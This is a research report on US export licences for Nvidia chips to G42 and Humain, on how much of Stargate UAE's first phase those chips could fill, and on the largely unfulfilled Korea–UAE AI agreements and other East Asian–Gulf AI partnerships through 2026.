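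BIS issued the first licences under the agreement only after the UAE had committed to a "reciprocal investment amount" in the US, according to TechInformed, citing Bloomberg. The licences covered several billion dollars of Nvidia chips. By Epoch AI's figures for server and network costs, a billion dollars pays for roughly 16,000 to 18,000 GB300s, so the first licences probably covered fewer than 100,000 chips, well short of the half million reported for 2025.

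A year later, the UAE Embassy's *UAE, US Deepen Investment in Key Sectors, Building on Foundational Partnership* (2026) described the UAE as significantly ahead of its first-year investment targets but did not give the targets. If the US-UAE Business Council's count of announced deals is right, they must have been lower than an equal yearly share of the total planned investment.

### How far 35,000 chips go

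In early November 2025 Trump said of Nvidia's most advanced chips that "we will not let anybody have them other than the United States". On 19 November the Commerce Department authorised exports of the GB300, then Nvidia's most advanced product, to G42 and to Humain, a Saudi government-backed AI company. The department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* allows each company to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s. Both must meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", and BIS will monitor their compliance.

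The department did not publish those requirements, and Hawkins reports in *US approves sale of 35,000 AI chips to UAE's G42, Saudis' Humain* that people familiar with the approvals would not describe them. Outsiders therefore can't tell which customers either company may serve, what it must report or what would cause it to lose the licence.

The approvals coincided with a visit to the United States by the Saudi crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman (Business Recorder, *US authorizes export of advanced American semiconductors to companies in Saudi, UAE*, 2025). In a statement that day, Al Otaiba again mentioned Emirati investment in American data centres, energy, chip factories and minerals. G42 (2025) called the approval a move "from planning to deployment" and said it would speed up projects including Stargate UAE.

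The power formula shows how much of the first phase these chips could fill, first in normal conditions and then at peak, with 14% added for equipment outside the racks:

**35,000 × 1.875 kW × 1.14 ≈ 75 megawatts**

**35,000 × 2.15 kW × 1.14 ≈ 86 megawatts**

G42's authorisation covered 37% to 43% of the first phase's 200 megawatts if that figure includes only computing equipment, or 45% to 60% if it also includes cooling. The first reading is more likely, and it means the project needed further licences, for G42 or its American partners, to fill the rest.

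| Quantity | GB300 chips | Megawatts of computing equipment |
|---|---|---|
| G42's authorisation, November 2025 | 35,000 | 75–86 |
| First phase of Stargate UAE | 81,000–94,000 | 200 |
| G42's reported share for one year | 100,000 | 214–245 |
| Capacity the UAE Embassy expected by the end of 2026 | 204,000–234,000 | 500 |
| Reported yearly total for the UAE | 500,000 | 1,070–1,230 |

The megawatts could be lower still, depending on how BIS interprets the word "equivalent" in the Commerce Department's statement. If BIS counts computing power, a newer chip such as Nvidia's Rubin would use more of the allowance than a GB300 and do more work per watt, so the authorised chips would fill a smaller part of the buildings.

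G42 might even have qualified for more chips under the Biden rule. The 320,000 older chips available to a vetted national company equal roughly 84,000 to 127,000 GB300s in TPP. But BIS could have refused to vet G42, and G42 could have received further authorisations after the one in 2025. The US government loosened its export controls on the UAE in July 2026 (Freifeld, 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*).

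### The dispute over exporting at this scale

Some American officials opposed the May agreement almost immediately. Much of the opposition came from the fear that Gulf buyers would pass American chips to China, the same fear that had led to the 2023 rule. Smuggling does happen, and in 2025 American prosecutors charged several people with using front companies and false paperwork to send Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia, Thailand and Singapore.

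These methods work best for individual servers that pass through traders' warehouses. Smuggling large numbers of chips out of a large campus looks like a fairly small risk. G42's 35,000 chips would fill about 486 racks, each weighing more than a tonne. To steal 1,000 chips, someone would have to empty 14 racks without the operator noticing the missing capacity. Theft is easier before installation, or in smaller data centres without an American operator. It may also become more tempting when the owner replaces old chips and has to dispose of them.

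Remote access is a more serious worry. A Chinese company can train a model on accelerators it does not own by renting time from a cloud provider, perhaps through a subsidiary in a third country, and sending only data across the border. Chinese technology companies already rent Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia this way. American export rules mainly cover shipments of goods, software and technical information, so they apply much less clearly to sales of computing time.

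The Diffusion rule had dealt with part of this problem. Buyers in exempt countries had to certify that they would not rent their chips to companies from other countries for training the most advanced closed models. The rule also required cloud providers to ask whether foreign customers planned to take a finished model abroad. The Trump administration dropped both measures along with the rest of the rule. On the same day, BIS issued guidance, which is weaker than a prohibition, about the possible consequences of letting Chinese developers train or run models on American chips.

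Protection at the Gulf campuses now depends on promised customer checks and unpublished licence conditions. A small lapse could matter, because a customer with hidden Chinese owners that rented 5% of G42's authorised chips would have access to 1,750 GB300s. The Diffusion rule let a buyer order roughly that number of H100s without a licence, and each GB300 is several times as powerful. American operators have good commercial and legal reasons to check their customers carefully, but the public evidence is too thin to rule this risk out.

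Critics also object to moving so much computing power abroad, even if China never gets to use it. The Biden White House wrote in January 2025 that it was essential not to "offshore this critical technology", and it designed the limits on cloud companies to keep the training of the most advanced models in the United States. Reuters reported that if all the proposed Gulf projects went ahead, the region would become a third centre of AI computing after the United States and China.

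The size of this problem depends on how much of the campus G42 and its partners build. The full 5 gigawatts would equal between a sixth and a quarter of the power Epoch AI expected American AI data centres to need by late 2027, but the first 200 megawatts would equal 1% or less. American companies were also due to receive 80% of the chips, and G42 had to build matching sites in the United States. However, American ownership gives limited protection if the host government changes policy or a war reaches the site.

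The effect of exporting chips to the Gulf also depends on whether the United States is short of chips or of places to put them. When Nvidia can't make enough accelerators, each one sent to Abu Dhabi is one fewer for an American data centre. But if American developers can't get electricity or permission to build, exports put chips to work that might otherwise sit in storage. American domestic policy can therefore push computing abroad. In *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity* (November 2026), Essaid suggested that uncertainty over that policy could give Gulf technology companies an edge.

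Supporters of the exports see them as a way to tie the Gulf states to American technology, and they usually warn that China will sell to the Gulf if the United States refuses. Soliman (2026), in *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*, a Middle East Institute memo, presents the November approvals as part of a wider "compute diplomacy" and as a precedent for regulating later AI agreements.

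This argument predates the Gulf deals. When BIS asked for comments on its 2022 rule, a member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would fill the gap left by American suppliers. BIS replied that it shared the concern about controls that put American companies at a disadvantage, but it then extended the controls to the Gulf.

The warning did not describe 2025 well. Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress that June that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, most or all of them for customers in China. The UAE alone was hoping for 500,000 faster chips a year from Nvidia. Kessler's department had also just cautioned companies about the legal risks of using Huawei's Ascend chips, which made the chips less attractive to any buyer that wanted American licences.

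The argument is stronger over a longer period. Huawei's output can grow, and a government that wants AI for its own offices needs far fewer chips than a 5-gigawatt campus does. G42 had already been a Huawei customer, and Chinese companies have continued to make offers in the Gulf.

G42's history is probably the best evidence on this question, and it doesn't fully support either camp. The company dropped Huawei as a supplier while its access to American chips was still uncertain, because it wanted those chips more than Huawei's. It would have had little reason to switch if the United States had ruled out sales, and it could have kept both suppliers if American chips had been freely available. American officials got what they wanted by making approval possible but conditional. They lose some of that leverage with every rack they approve, though Nvidia's yearly releases restore part of it because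 data centre owners will soon want the next generation.

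## November 2025 to 2026: the Korea–UAE agreements and the Seoul investment forum

On 18 November 2025, the day before the United States approved chip sales to G42, South Korean President Lee Jae Myung met Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed in Abu Dhabi. The two governments agreed to cooperate on AI, and Lee's office announced that South Korea would join Stargate UAE. The office estimated the visit's benefits in AI and defence at $35 billion. In May 2026, Korean companies pitched to Emirati funds at an investment forum in Seoul. As of early December 2026, neither meeting had led to a publicly known AI contract or investment.

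### What the two governments signed

The UAE and Korean presidents watched officials exchange seven documents, three of which concern AI. *UAE, Korean Presidents witness exchange of multiple memoranda of understanding* (2025), on Mohamed bin Zayed's website, lists the documents and the people who exchanged them.

| Document | Parties | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic AI Cooperation Framework | South Korea's National AI Strategy Committee and an Abu Dhabi technology council | Cooperation on AI investment and infrastructure, supply chains, adoption and research |
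| MoU on AI | South Korea's science ministry and the UAE's minister of state for AI | Exchanges of experts, help for Korean companies that want to join Emirati data-centre projects |
| Nuclear and AI partnership | ENEC and KEPCO, the owners of Barakah | Small reactors, AI in plant operations, joint entry into other countries' markets |

The other four deal with space, biohealth, intellectual property and the running of a joint economic committee.

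The descriptions of the first two documents come from Asia Business Daily's *Korea and UAE to Jointly Pursue 'UAE Stargate Project' and More*, which summarises a Korean government announcement. The public summaries include no budget, purchase or penalty for inaction. It is also not entirely clear who the Emirati party to the framework is. The article gives the name of one Abu Dhabi body, the Advanced Technology Research Council, with the initials of another, the Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council (AIATC). The initials are probably right, because AIATC sets Abu Dhabi's policy on AI investment, while the research council runs laboratories.

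Khaldoon Al Mubarak handed over both the framework and the AI MoU for the UAE, and science minister Bae Kyung-hoon did so for South Korea. Al Mubarak chairs the Executive Affairs Authority, an Abu Dhabi government body, and runs Mubadala, one of the funds that South Korea hopes will invest.

The published descriptions of the nuclear and AI partnership mainly cover joint projects abroad and the use of AI to run nuclear plants, as CDO Magazine reported in *Korea, UAE Sign AI Partnership Tied to $20.5 Billion Stargate Infra Push* (2025). They do not describe Korean-built reactors powering Emirati data centres, though the partnership's title might suggest this. Ha Jung-woo, Lee's senior secretary for AI, hoped the partnership would grow into a bigger business than the $20 billion Barakah plant, with hydrogen and carbon capture sold alongside reactors.

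The presidents also adopted the *Joint Declaration between the Republic of Korea and the United Arab Emirates* (2025), which the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs has published in full in English. In it, they promised to "actively explore concrete projects for cooperation" in AI and semiconductors, such as very large data centres that the two countries would build and run together, and ports that use AI. The passage contains no company, sum, site or date, and the declaration does not mention Stargate UAE. Its firmest promise on AI is to start a dialogue between ministries.

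The Korean version, *한-UAE 공동선언* (South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025), is a little stronger. It uses a phrase that means "identify and pursue" where the English has "explore". A Korean reader could reasonably expect projects to go ahead, rather than just the search for projects that the English suggests, but neither wording obliges anyone to build a data centre.

South Korea's place in Stargate UAE therefore depends on the framework and officials' statements to reporters. Ha said at a briefing that South Korea would help build a power grid for the project from nuclear, gas and renewable sources, according to Reuters' *South Korea agrees to join UAEs Stargate AI data centre project*. South Korea also promised to help build computing power. Reuters listed no Korean company among those behind the first gigawatt.

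The port project is much smaller but better defined. The two governments chose Busan in South Korea and Khalifa Port in Abu Dhabi as test sites for "physical AI", meaning AI that controls machines such as cranes and vehicles. South Korea already operates fully automated terminals, so its companies would be selling a kind of work they have done before.

### The bodies meant to carry it out

Between them, the declaration, the MoU and the briefings created at least five channels for follow-up.

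| Channel | Members | Task | Known activity by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Envoys | Lee's chief of staff, Kang Hoon-sik, and Al Mubarak | Share progress and report to the presidents | Al Mubarak in Seoul in January and September 2026, Kang in Abu Dhabi in February |
| Foreign-ministry task force | Senior officials in both ministries | See that the summit agreements are carried out | None publicly known |
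| Dialogue between ministries | Senior officials | AI governance, cybersecurity, resilience of chip supply | None publicly known |
| AI policy body | Directors from the Korean science ministry and the Emirati AI minister's office | Carry out the AI MoU | None publicly known |
| Working groups | Ministries, companies and specialised institutions | Plan projects in each sector | The forum of May 2026 |

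Of these, only the dialogue between ministries has a mandate for "responsible AI governance". The presidents did not define the phrase, which could cover who may rent computing power at a jointly run data centre, how an operator should report a security breach, or general ethical principles shared by both countries. They also asked the same officials to discuss chip supply, which is a more urgent commercial matter for both countries and could easily take up most of the time. The May forum was the main event of the AI partnership's first year, and public accounts of it cover infrastructure, models, services and investment but do not mention governance.

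The two envoys probably matter most. A Korean ministry that gets no answer from Abu Dhabi can go through Kang to Al Mubarak, who sees the Emirati president and runs a large fund. But Al Mubarak also deals with the United States and China, both much larger powers than South Korea. In June 2026 he met the American commerce secretary to review a year of investment between their countries, according to the UAE Embassy. China Radio International reported that he met China's top diplomat, Wang Yi, in Beijing on 13 October as the UAE president's envoy for China.

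### How Seoul reached $35 billion

The $35 billion consists of $20 billion for AI infrastructure and $15 billion for defence. Lee's office then added $70.4 billion for Korean culture, bringing the total Kang announced to more than $100 billion. Asia Business Daily reported that the office described this total as "economic added value".

The AI part of the estimate is the starting cost of the whole Stargate UAE project. Asia Business Daily's *Announcement of Korea-UAE Summit Achievements* puts the size of Stargate UAE at $20 billion, or 30 trillion won, and CDO Magazine describes the same 30 trillion won as the initial investment of "global companies". Son (2025), in *South Korea, UAE to team up for exports of defence equipment*, reports that the presidential office valued the data-centre project at a minimum of $20 billion. The estimate therefore includes money that will go to Nvidia for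 accelerators and to Emirati contractors for concrete. Ha acknowledged this when he told reporters that "a significant portion" of the investment would become revenue for Korean companies, though he did not say how much.

Epoch AI's cost figures give a rough idea of what that portion could be. Korean builders and makers of power equipment could compete for the part that does not go on servers and networks, about $12 billion in every $38 billion:

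**$20 billion × 12 ÷ 38 ≈ $6.3 billion**

If Korean companies won a quarter of this work, they would earn about $1.6 billion, or 8% of the figure that Lee's office announced. Winning half would earn them about $3.2 billion, but that seems very optimistic for a site that an Emirati company is building. Sales of Korean memory would add to this, but they did not depend on the summit, since Samsung and SK hynix had signed initial agreements to supply memory for OpenAI's Stargate data centres in October, a month earlier. Orders for Korean-designed chips would be a real gain, but no one had announced any.

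Non-oil trade between Korea and the UAE came to $6.6 billion in 2024, according to the Abu Dhabi Media Office. Korean revenue of $20 billion from one project would equal about three years of trade at that level, counting both imports and exports.

It's also unclear what the "initial investment" would build. At Epoch AI's rate, $20 billion is far too much for the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE and too little for the full gigawatt. Press reports have converted the same 30 trillion won into anything from $20 billion to the $26.5 billion given by Middle East AI News. CDO Magazine's $20.5 billion implies about 1,460 won to the dollar, close to the exchange rate in November 2025.

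The rest of the total is $15 billion for defence and $70.4 billion for culture. The defence figure is the possible value of contracts that Kang believed the summit had made more likely. The culture figure is based on a forecast of market value by 2030, and Kang called the effect difficult to quantify. The total has no clear meaning because it adds together a project's cost, possible orders and the future size of a market.

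On his return from Abu Dhabi in February 2026, Kang told reporters that the two countries would pursue projects worth more than $65 billion, Asia Economy reported. Defence accounted for $35 billion, the same amount as defence and AI combined in November. The other $30 billion was the Emirati investment pledge of 2023. The $20 billion for AI infrastructure was not listed separately. Adding the November and February figures would count possible defence sales twice and include the 2023 pledge.

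Two days after the summit, South Korea's trade promotion agency, KOTRA, held a much smaller event that gives a better sense of what Korean AI companies were negotiating. It brought 23 small and medium-sized companies to Abu Dhabi, eight in AI and fifteen in energy, for 217 meetings with 69 potential clients and partners from the region. KOTRA estimated the potential contracts at $12.85 million, according to Asia Business Daily's *KOTRA Hosts 'Korea-UAE AI and Energy Economic Cooperation Plaza' in Abu Dhabi*. That is about $59,000 a meeting, and less than 0.1% of the $20 billion. The estimate leaves out big groups such as Samsung, whose chairman was due to attend a separate roundtable the day before, but it is based on possible deals the companies had discussed with specific buyers.

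### From the summit to the forum

On 18 December 2025, a month after the announcement, Korea's industry minister, Kim Jung-kwan, met Sultan Al Jaber, the UAE's industry minister and head of its national oil company, ADNOC, in Seoul. Kim listed what Korean companies could offer, from semiconductors and cooling to building and operating data centres. He then asked for detailed information about Stargate UAE and for the Emirati government's help in bringing companies together, according to Asia Business Daily's *Government Accelerates AI and Energy Cooperation with UAE*. His request for information suggests that Korea's role in the project was still undefined.

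The oil and gas business discussed at the same meeting was much further along. Samsung E&A had a $1.71 billion contract to build a methanol plant for ADNOC, and two Korean shipyards had won $2.07 billion of orders for gas carriers, with delivery due by the second half of 2028. For these deals, ADNOC had decided what it needed, chosen a supplier and agreed a price, while Korean officials were still offering a broad range of skills to Stargate UAE in the hope of winning work.

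The working groups also took time to set up. Ha had promised that they would be in place before the end of 2025, with companies and specialised institutions as members. In February 2026 Kang said that the two sides would form a group for each sector and that the groups would meet every two weeks. EnterpriseAM described their job as turning pledges into contracts before the next summit. Kang also expected Al Mubarak to visit South Korea in March or April to check on progress.

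War then broke out between Iran and the United States and Israel, and that visit probably did not happen, because press accounts of Al Mubarak's September visit dated his previous trip to January. In March Ha told reporters that meetings with the UAE had continued in a "very difficult environment" and that AI cooperation could speed up once the conflict ended (Lee and Yang, 2026, *South Korea Presidential aide says AI cooperation with UAE could accelerate*). He reasoned that the UAE would need stronger defences. That is a plausible argument for Korean missiles and military software, but it is less convincing for data centres, because the war made Abu Dhabi a riskier place to build them.

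### The forum of 13 May 2026

The public-private working group for AI organised its first big event at the Grand InterContinental Parnas hotel in Seoul. Three Korean bodies hosted it. The science ministry runs AI policy and had signed the AI MoU. The industry ministry looks after manufacturers and exporters. The National AI Strategy Committee coordinates the ministries on behalf of the president and was South Korea's party to the framework.

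The UAE sent 25 people under Mohammad Alhawi, undersecretary of its Ministry of Investment. Zawya carried the ministry's own account, which lists the main organisations in the delegation:

- Core42, the cloud company of G42, could test Korean chips or buy them.
- MGX, the state-backed AI investor, could buy stakes in Korean companies or put money into data centres.
- Mubadala and the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, the two large sovereign funds, could invest in almost anything but had no special need for AI hardware.
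- The Advanced Technology Research Council and its Technology Innovation Institute, which develops AI models, could work with Korean researchers.

The list does not include Khazna, which is building Stargate UAE and would be the natural customer for Korean construction, cooling and batteries. The published lists name only the main organisations, so one of the 25 may have come from Khazna. If not, Korean companies that wanted work at the campus were speaking mostly to investors and researchers.

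The day began with talks between vice-ministers. According to the Emirati account, they agreed on the importance of "establishing a structured cooperative framework" for AI. Their governments had already signed a Strategic AI Cooperation Framework in November, less than six months earlier, so either that framework had settled very little or the vice-ministers were repeating it out of politeness.

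A panel of senior officials then discussed data centres that run on neural processing units (NPUs), the low-power AI chips that several Korean companies design, and services based on models trained in each country's own language. Both subjects suit South Korea, which wants foreign customers for its chips and has companies that train Korean-language models. NPUs fit Stargate UAE less well, because its partners had already chosen Nvidia racks for the first phase. A separate pilot data centre would be an easier place to try them, and the Korean vice-minister for science, Ryu Je-myung, said he wanted "demonstrations of low-power, high-efficiency AI data centres". He also wanted a Korean role at Stargate UAE, although his government had announced that role in November as if it were already agreed.

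In the afternoon, Korean companies gave pitches on AI semiconductors, AI infrastructure and AI technology. Neither the Korean ministries nor the UAE Ministry of Investment named the companies in their published accounts. Korean NPU designers such as Rebellions and FuriosaAI are obvious candidates for the semiconductor pitches, but nobody has confirmed that they took part. Business matching followed, in which organisers pair companies with investors or buyers for private talks. During the visit, the delegation also toured technology and semiconductor plants, which the published accounts did not name either.

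| Step | What a fund or buyer gains | What a Korean company gains |
|---|---|---|
| Vice-ministerial talks | An idea of which projects both governments would help with permits or public money | Official backing to mention in later negotiations |
| Panel | A quick view of what South Korea wants to sell | A hint of what the UAE might pay for |
| Pitches | A comparison of many companies in one afternoon | Several large investors in the same room |
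| Matched meetings | Private answers about prices, customers and finances | The name of the person who decides |
| Site tours | Proof that factories exist and work | A chance to show scale and quality |

Small companies benefit most. A start-up with a hundred employees could spend months trying to get a meeting with Mubadala that Samsung could get without a ministry's introduction. Funds also benefit, because the ministries have presumably removed the weakest applicants. But the ministries may favour companies that fit national policy, so a careful investor would also look at companies they did not select.

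Most of the work comes after such a meeting. An interested fund signs a confidentiality agreement, studies the company's accounts and contracts, negotiates a price and asks its investment committee for approval. A data-centre operator interested in a new chip needs samples, then weeks or months to run its own models on them and find out how much software it would have to rewrite. Either process can end without a deal, even after a very good first meeting.

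Government support could shorten some of these steps, for instance if South Korea paid for a test site. But the Korean ministries can't make an Emirati fund invest, and they have no say over the equipment OpenAI or Oracle will accept in a building they plan to use. The forum also had no control over American export licences for Nvidia's chips. Nobody is known to have arrived with a site, a specification and a budget for a Korean-equipped data centre, although the delegates had plenty of capital and the Koreans had many products to offer.

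Coverage published on the day gives little indication of how the meetings went. Digital Today reported that the vice-ministerial talks and the panel had finished but described the afternoon's events as still to come, as did Asia Business Daily in *Korean Semiconductor Technology and UAE Investment Power Combine*. Both relied on announcements that the ministries had issued before the pitches. The available accounts do not give the number of meetings or the value of possible contracts. KOTRA had published both figures within a day of its event in Abu Dhabi.

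Song Sang-hoon of the National AI Strategy Committee nevertheless called the forum the first result of the earlier cooperation, and Alhawi cited Barakah and the Korean role in Stargate UAE as proof that cooperation was "already delivering tangible outcomes". This was true of Barakah, where four Korean reactors were producing electricity, but no Korean contract at Stargate UAE was publicly known. The Korean government had the more modest and sensible aim of following the forum with joint projects and sales in other countries, so that it would not be a one-off exchange.

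### The second half of 2026

In June, Kim Woo-chang, the South Korean president's secretary for national AI policy, spoke of growing cooperation with the UAE in AI and other fields, Aletihad reported. In mid-September, the Abu Dhabi Chamber of Commerce and Industry brought a delegation to South Korea. The May forum had dealt only with AI, but the delegation's agenda covered eight sectors, including AI, water, healthcare and farming technology, according to Edaily's *한-UAE 특별 전략 파트너십, 아부다비 대표단 방한으로 한 걸음 더* (2026). The chamber's business meeting in Seoul drew 55 companies from Abu Dhabi and South Korea, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan.

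Al Mubarak met President Lee in Seoul on 18 September, the day after the chamber's delegation was due to leave. Lee called for concrete achievements and asked that Al Mubarak and Kang stay in close contact. He also thanked the UAE for giving South Korea priority in oil supplies in March, during the war. That priority was probably the most valuable thing South Korea had received from the relationship all year. The two countries have stored Emirati crude together since 2023, and South Korea has the first right to buy it in an emergency. The previous November, Emirati officials had asked to expand the store from 4 million to 10 million barrels.

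In February the governments had left much of the AI work to their next summit, agreeing to settle specific AI projects by then and to adopt a plan for joint nuclear exports. The MoU on the $30 billion was also due at the summit. Kang had delivered a letter from Lee inviting Sheikh Mohamed to South Korea. In September the Korea Herald reported speculation that the summit would take place there in October, but neither government had confirmed a date. By early December there was no public sign that it had taken place.

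The wait shows a weakness of diplomacy between leaders. A planned summit gives officials a deadline, and they often finish agreements in the last few weeks before it. But it also gives them a reason to save good announcements for the meeting, so a postponement can delay projects that were nearly ready. Sheikh Mohamed's postponed 2023 visit had similarly delayed news of the investment pledge.

The known results up to early December 2026 fall almost entirely into the first of the four stages.

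| Stage | AI projects under the Korea–UAE agreements |
|---|---|
| Announced value | $20 billion for Stargate UAE, the framework and the AI MoU, a port project at Busan and Khalifa, proposed low-power data centres |
| Signed commitment | None publicly known |
| Money spent | None publicly known, apart from the cost of meetings |
| Capacity in operation | None |

The table may miss some deals. Emirati funds can buy shares in private Korean companies without announcing it, and a Korean supplier might already have a subcontract from a firm working for Khazna. A larger contract would be harder to miss, because the Korean government would have good reason to publicise it and companies listed in Korea must disclose major orders.

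The lack of deals does not prove that the pitches failed, because less than seven months had passed since the forum and a fund can easily take longer than that to make a single investment. A pilot data centre with Korean chips also remains realistic, since it could be small, would not need Nvidia's hardware, and could be built somewhere other than the main campus.

The record is worse for Stargate UAE. Officials in Seoul announced in November 2025 that Korean companies would help build the project, but construction of the first phase's two buildings has since finished with no publicly known Korean contractor. Korean companies may still find work in batteries, the grid connection and maintenance. Their larger opportunity is the remaining 800 megawatts of the cluster and the rest of the campus, for which the UAE is now changing its plans.

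## 2024 to 2026: Saudi, Qatari, Japanese, Taiwanese and Chinese partnerships

South Korea and the UAE began with an agreement between governments and then looked for projects. In some other pairings, a company moved first. Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, tested Korean AI chips at its own sites, and the Chinese company Alibaba opened cloud data centres in Riyadh with Saudi partners. These projects are tiny compared with Stargate UAE, but talks led by ministries, such as Saudi Arabia's AI talks with South Korea and Japan, have mostly produced only agreements to keep talking.

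The partners also get different things from each type of deal. Buying equipment gives the buyer computing power, while a fund that buys shares in a supplier can make money without adding computing power in its own country. Partners in a joint operation share a site and its income for years. A statement of intent requires almost no spending, and either side can drop it.

| Pairing | Who pays | Who supplies | What they agreed | What exists |
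|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea–UAE | G42 for the buildings; Korean share undefined | Korean firms offer grid equipment, batteries and chips | Statements of intent | No known Korean-built AI capacity |
| South Korea–Saudi Arabia | Aramco and its venture fund | Rebellions, a Korean chip designer | Share purchase, MoU on chip supply | Server racks at Aramco |
| Japan–UAE, in Abu Dhabi | G42 | Mostly American firms; SoftBank's task undefined | MoU | Two buildings, not yet in service |
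| Japan–UAE, in Akita | Perhaps Mubadala | Not known | Nothing public | Nothing |
| Taiwan–UAE | Abu Dhabi funds, in reported talks | TSMC | Nothing | No factory |
| China–Saudi Arabia | Chinese cloud companies and Saudi partners | Alibaba, Huawei | Joint venture, investment pledges | Cloud data centres in Riyadh |
| China–UAE | Alibaba | Alibaba | Its own investment | Two data centres in Dubai |

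### Saudi Arabia and Korean chips

Rebellions designs neural processing units (NPUs) for running trained AI models. In July 2024 Aramco's $500 million venture arm, Wa'ed Ventures, invested $15 million in the company, according to Bloomberg (2024). Aramco also signed an MoU on chip supply that year. Rebellions then delivered racks and completed trials at Aramco's facilities, and opened a Riyadh subsidiary for sales and technical work, according to The Startup Scene's *Korean AI Chipmaker Rebellions Opens Its First Saudi Entity in Riyadh*.

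This sequence avoided several of the problems that have slowed the Korea–UAE agreements. Wa'ed's parent company, Aramco, already had data centres and work for the chips, so Rebellions did not need a new building or a place in someone else's project. Aramco could also test a few racks without giving up its other suppliers. The investment was $15 million, a loss that a venture fund could absorb.

The chips have not yet led to a large order. In September 2026, two years after the investment, Rebellions' chief executive, Sunghyun Park, told the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah (2026) that the company was discussing an AI data centre with Humain, the Saudi government-backed AI company, and the telecommunications group STC. It would be Rebellions' first full data centre in Saudi Arabia. Neither Rebellions nor Aramco has said how many chips Aramco uses. Park also put Wa'ed's investment at $20 million.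 The difference could reflect a later top-up or an imprecise figure.

Rebellions has raised most of its money elsewhere. Its September 2025 round brought in $250 million at a valuation of $1.4 billion, and Wamda's *Rebellions closes $250 million Series C, powering AI chip deployment across KSA* (2025) names no Saudi fund among the backers. One backer was the venture arm of Pegatron, a Taiwanese electronics manufacturer that builds servers.

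Park argued that Humain wants to run Nvidia's products alongside others, both American and non-American. He has an obvious interest in saying so, and Humain's large purchases so far have been American. By the end of August 2026, Humain was serving customers from AMD accelerators connected by Cisco equipment, according to TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). In October it announced another 84 megawatts of Nvidia systems, including 50 megawatts for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026).

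If the 84 megawatts refers to power for computing equipment and Humain uses it all for GB300 racks, it would support roughly 34,000 to 39,000 chips. That is close to the 35,000 GB300s that the United States authorised for Humain in November 2025, although the company may be planning to use a newer model under a later licence. Either way, East Asian suppliers benefit without signing agreements in Saudi Arabia, because TSMC makes the main processors for both Nvidia and AMD, and Samsung sells memory to both.

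Another Korean chip designer, FuriosaAI, signed an MoU with Aramco in September 2024. It raised $620 million in October 2026, and the published list of investors included an Abu Dhabi company, NeoFort Holding, but no Saudi investor. *FuriosaAI raises $620 million for RNGD* (Peddie, 2026) reports that six international investors contributed a combined $110 million, so NeoFort's share must be smaller, and probably much smaller. South Korea's National Growth Fund committed $280 million. The round closed five months after the Seoul forum, but no public evidence links NeoFort's investment to the forum or to the UAE's $30 billion pledge.

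The largest known Korean contract in this field is for software. As at Aramco, the paid work began with a specific job the customer needed done. In 2023 a Saudi ministry hired the Korean internet company Naver to build "digital twins" of five cities, three-dimensional computer models that planners can use to simulate traffic or flooding. The contract was worth about $100 million over five years. In 2024 Naver signed an MoU with the Saudi data and AI authority covering areas including data centres and Arabic language models.

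### What the ministers discussed

South Korea's industry minister, Kim Jung-kwan, visited Riyadh on 13 and 14 June 2026. South Korea's MoU with Saudi Arabia concerns oil and gas, as Yoo (2026) explains in the Korean government's account, although the headline is *MOU with Saudi Arabia raises cooperation in energy, minerals, AI*. The MoU mentions AI as a way to improve energy technology, in a list that also includes oil storage and pipelines. The ministers discussed extending cooperation to AI more broadly but announced no project.

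Kim's more pressing reason to go was South Korea's supply of crude oil and naphtha, a raw material for plastics. In April, during the disruption caused by the war with Iran, Saudi Arabia had promised South Korea priority in deliveries of both. The Asia Business Daily's *Saudi Arabia Reaffirms Crude Oil and Naphtha Supply to Korea* (2026) reports that the two sides agreed in June to make sure the promised volumes arrived by the end of the year.

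Kim also reviewed two industrial ventures that are much better defined than anything in AI. Hyundai and the Public Investment Fund are building a car factory that should produce 50,000 vehicles a year, starting in 2027. HD Hyundai Heavy Industries and Aramco are partners in a shipyard that plans to build about 40 vessels a year. In both cases the Saudi side is a shareholder in the local factory, which gives it a reason to solve problems, and outsiders can check production against a stated output. A Korean-equipped data centre could work the same way, with a Saudi owner, a Korean shareholder and a fixed number of megawatts.

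In October 2025 a South Korean vice-minister, Moon Sin-hak, proposed cooperation with Saudi Arabia on semiconductors and data centres, and his Saudi counterpart welcomed the idea, according to The Asia Business Daily. Nine months later the Saudi technology minister, Abdullah Al-Swaha, visited South Korea and discussed semiconductors and digital infrastructure again. MEA Tech Watch's *Saudi Arabia and South Korea Strengthen AI and Digital Economy Partnership* (2026) lists meetings with ministers and a venture investor but no signed agreement.

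The two governments have done better with a smaller financial project. In November 2022, a Saudi and a Korean state venture investor agreed to create a joint fund for start-ups and small companies, and by June 2023 they had set it up with $160 million, according to South Korea's presidential office (2023). The UAE's 2023 pledge was almost 190 times as large but has progressed far more slowly. The joint fund may do little for AI because it can invest in many kinds of company, but its managers had a fixed sum and the authority to invest it.

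Kim was due to travel from Riyadh to Qatar for talks on energy, construction and new industries. No AI infrastructure deal between Qatar and an East Asian partner is publicly known.

### SoftBank's undefined role, and Gulf money in Japan

SoftBank is one of the six companies behind Stargate UAE, but its role is unclear. SoftBank Group's *Global Tech Alliance Launches Stargate UAE* (2025) states that G42 builds the cluster, OpenAI and Oracle operate it, Nvidia supplies the computers, and Cisco provides networking and security. It specifies no task or investment amount for SoftBank. SoftBank's chief executive, Masayoshi Son, wrote only that the company was "proud to support" the project.

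The project may not need SoftBank's money. IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center for Stargate UAE* (2025) reports that G42 said it would fund the buildings, and Epoch AI thinks G42 probably owns the chips as well. SoftBank and the other partners signed a memorandum of understanding, according to IEEE ComSoc. SoftBank could still lend money, buy shares in a later phase or introduce customers, but it has not announced any of these.

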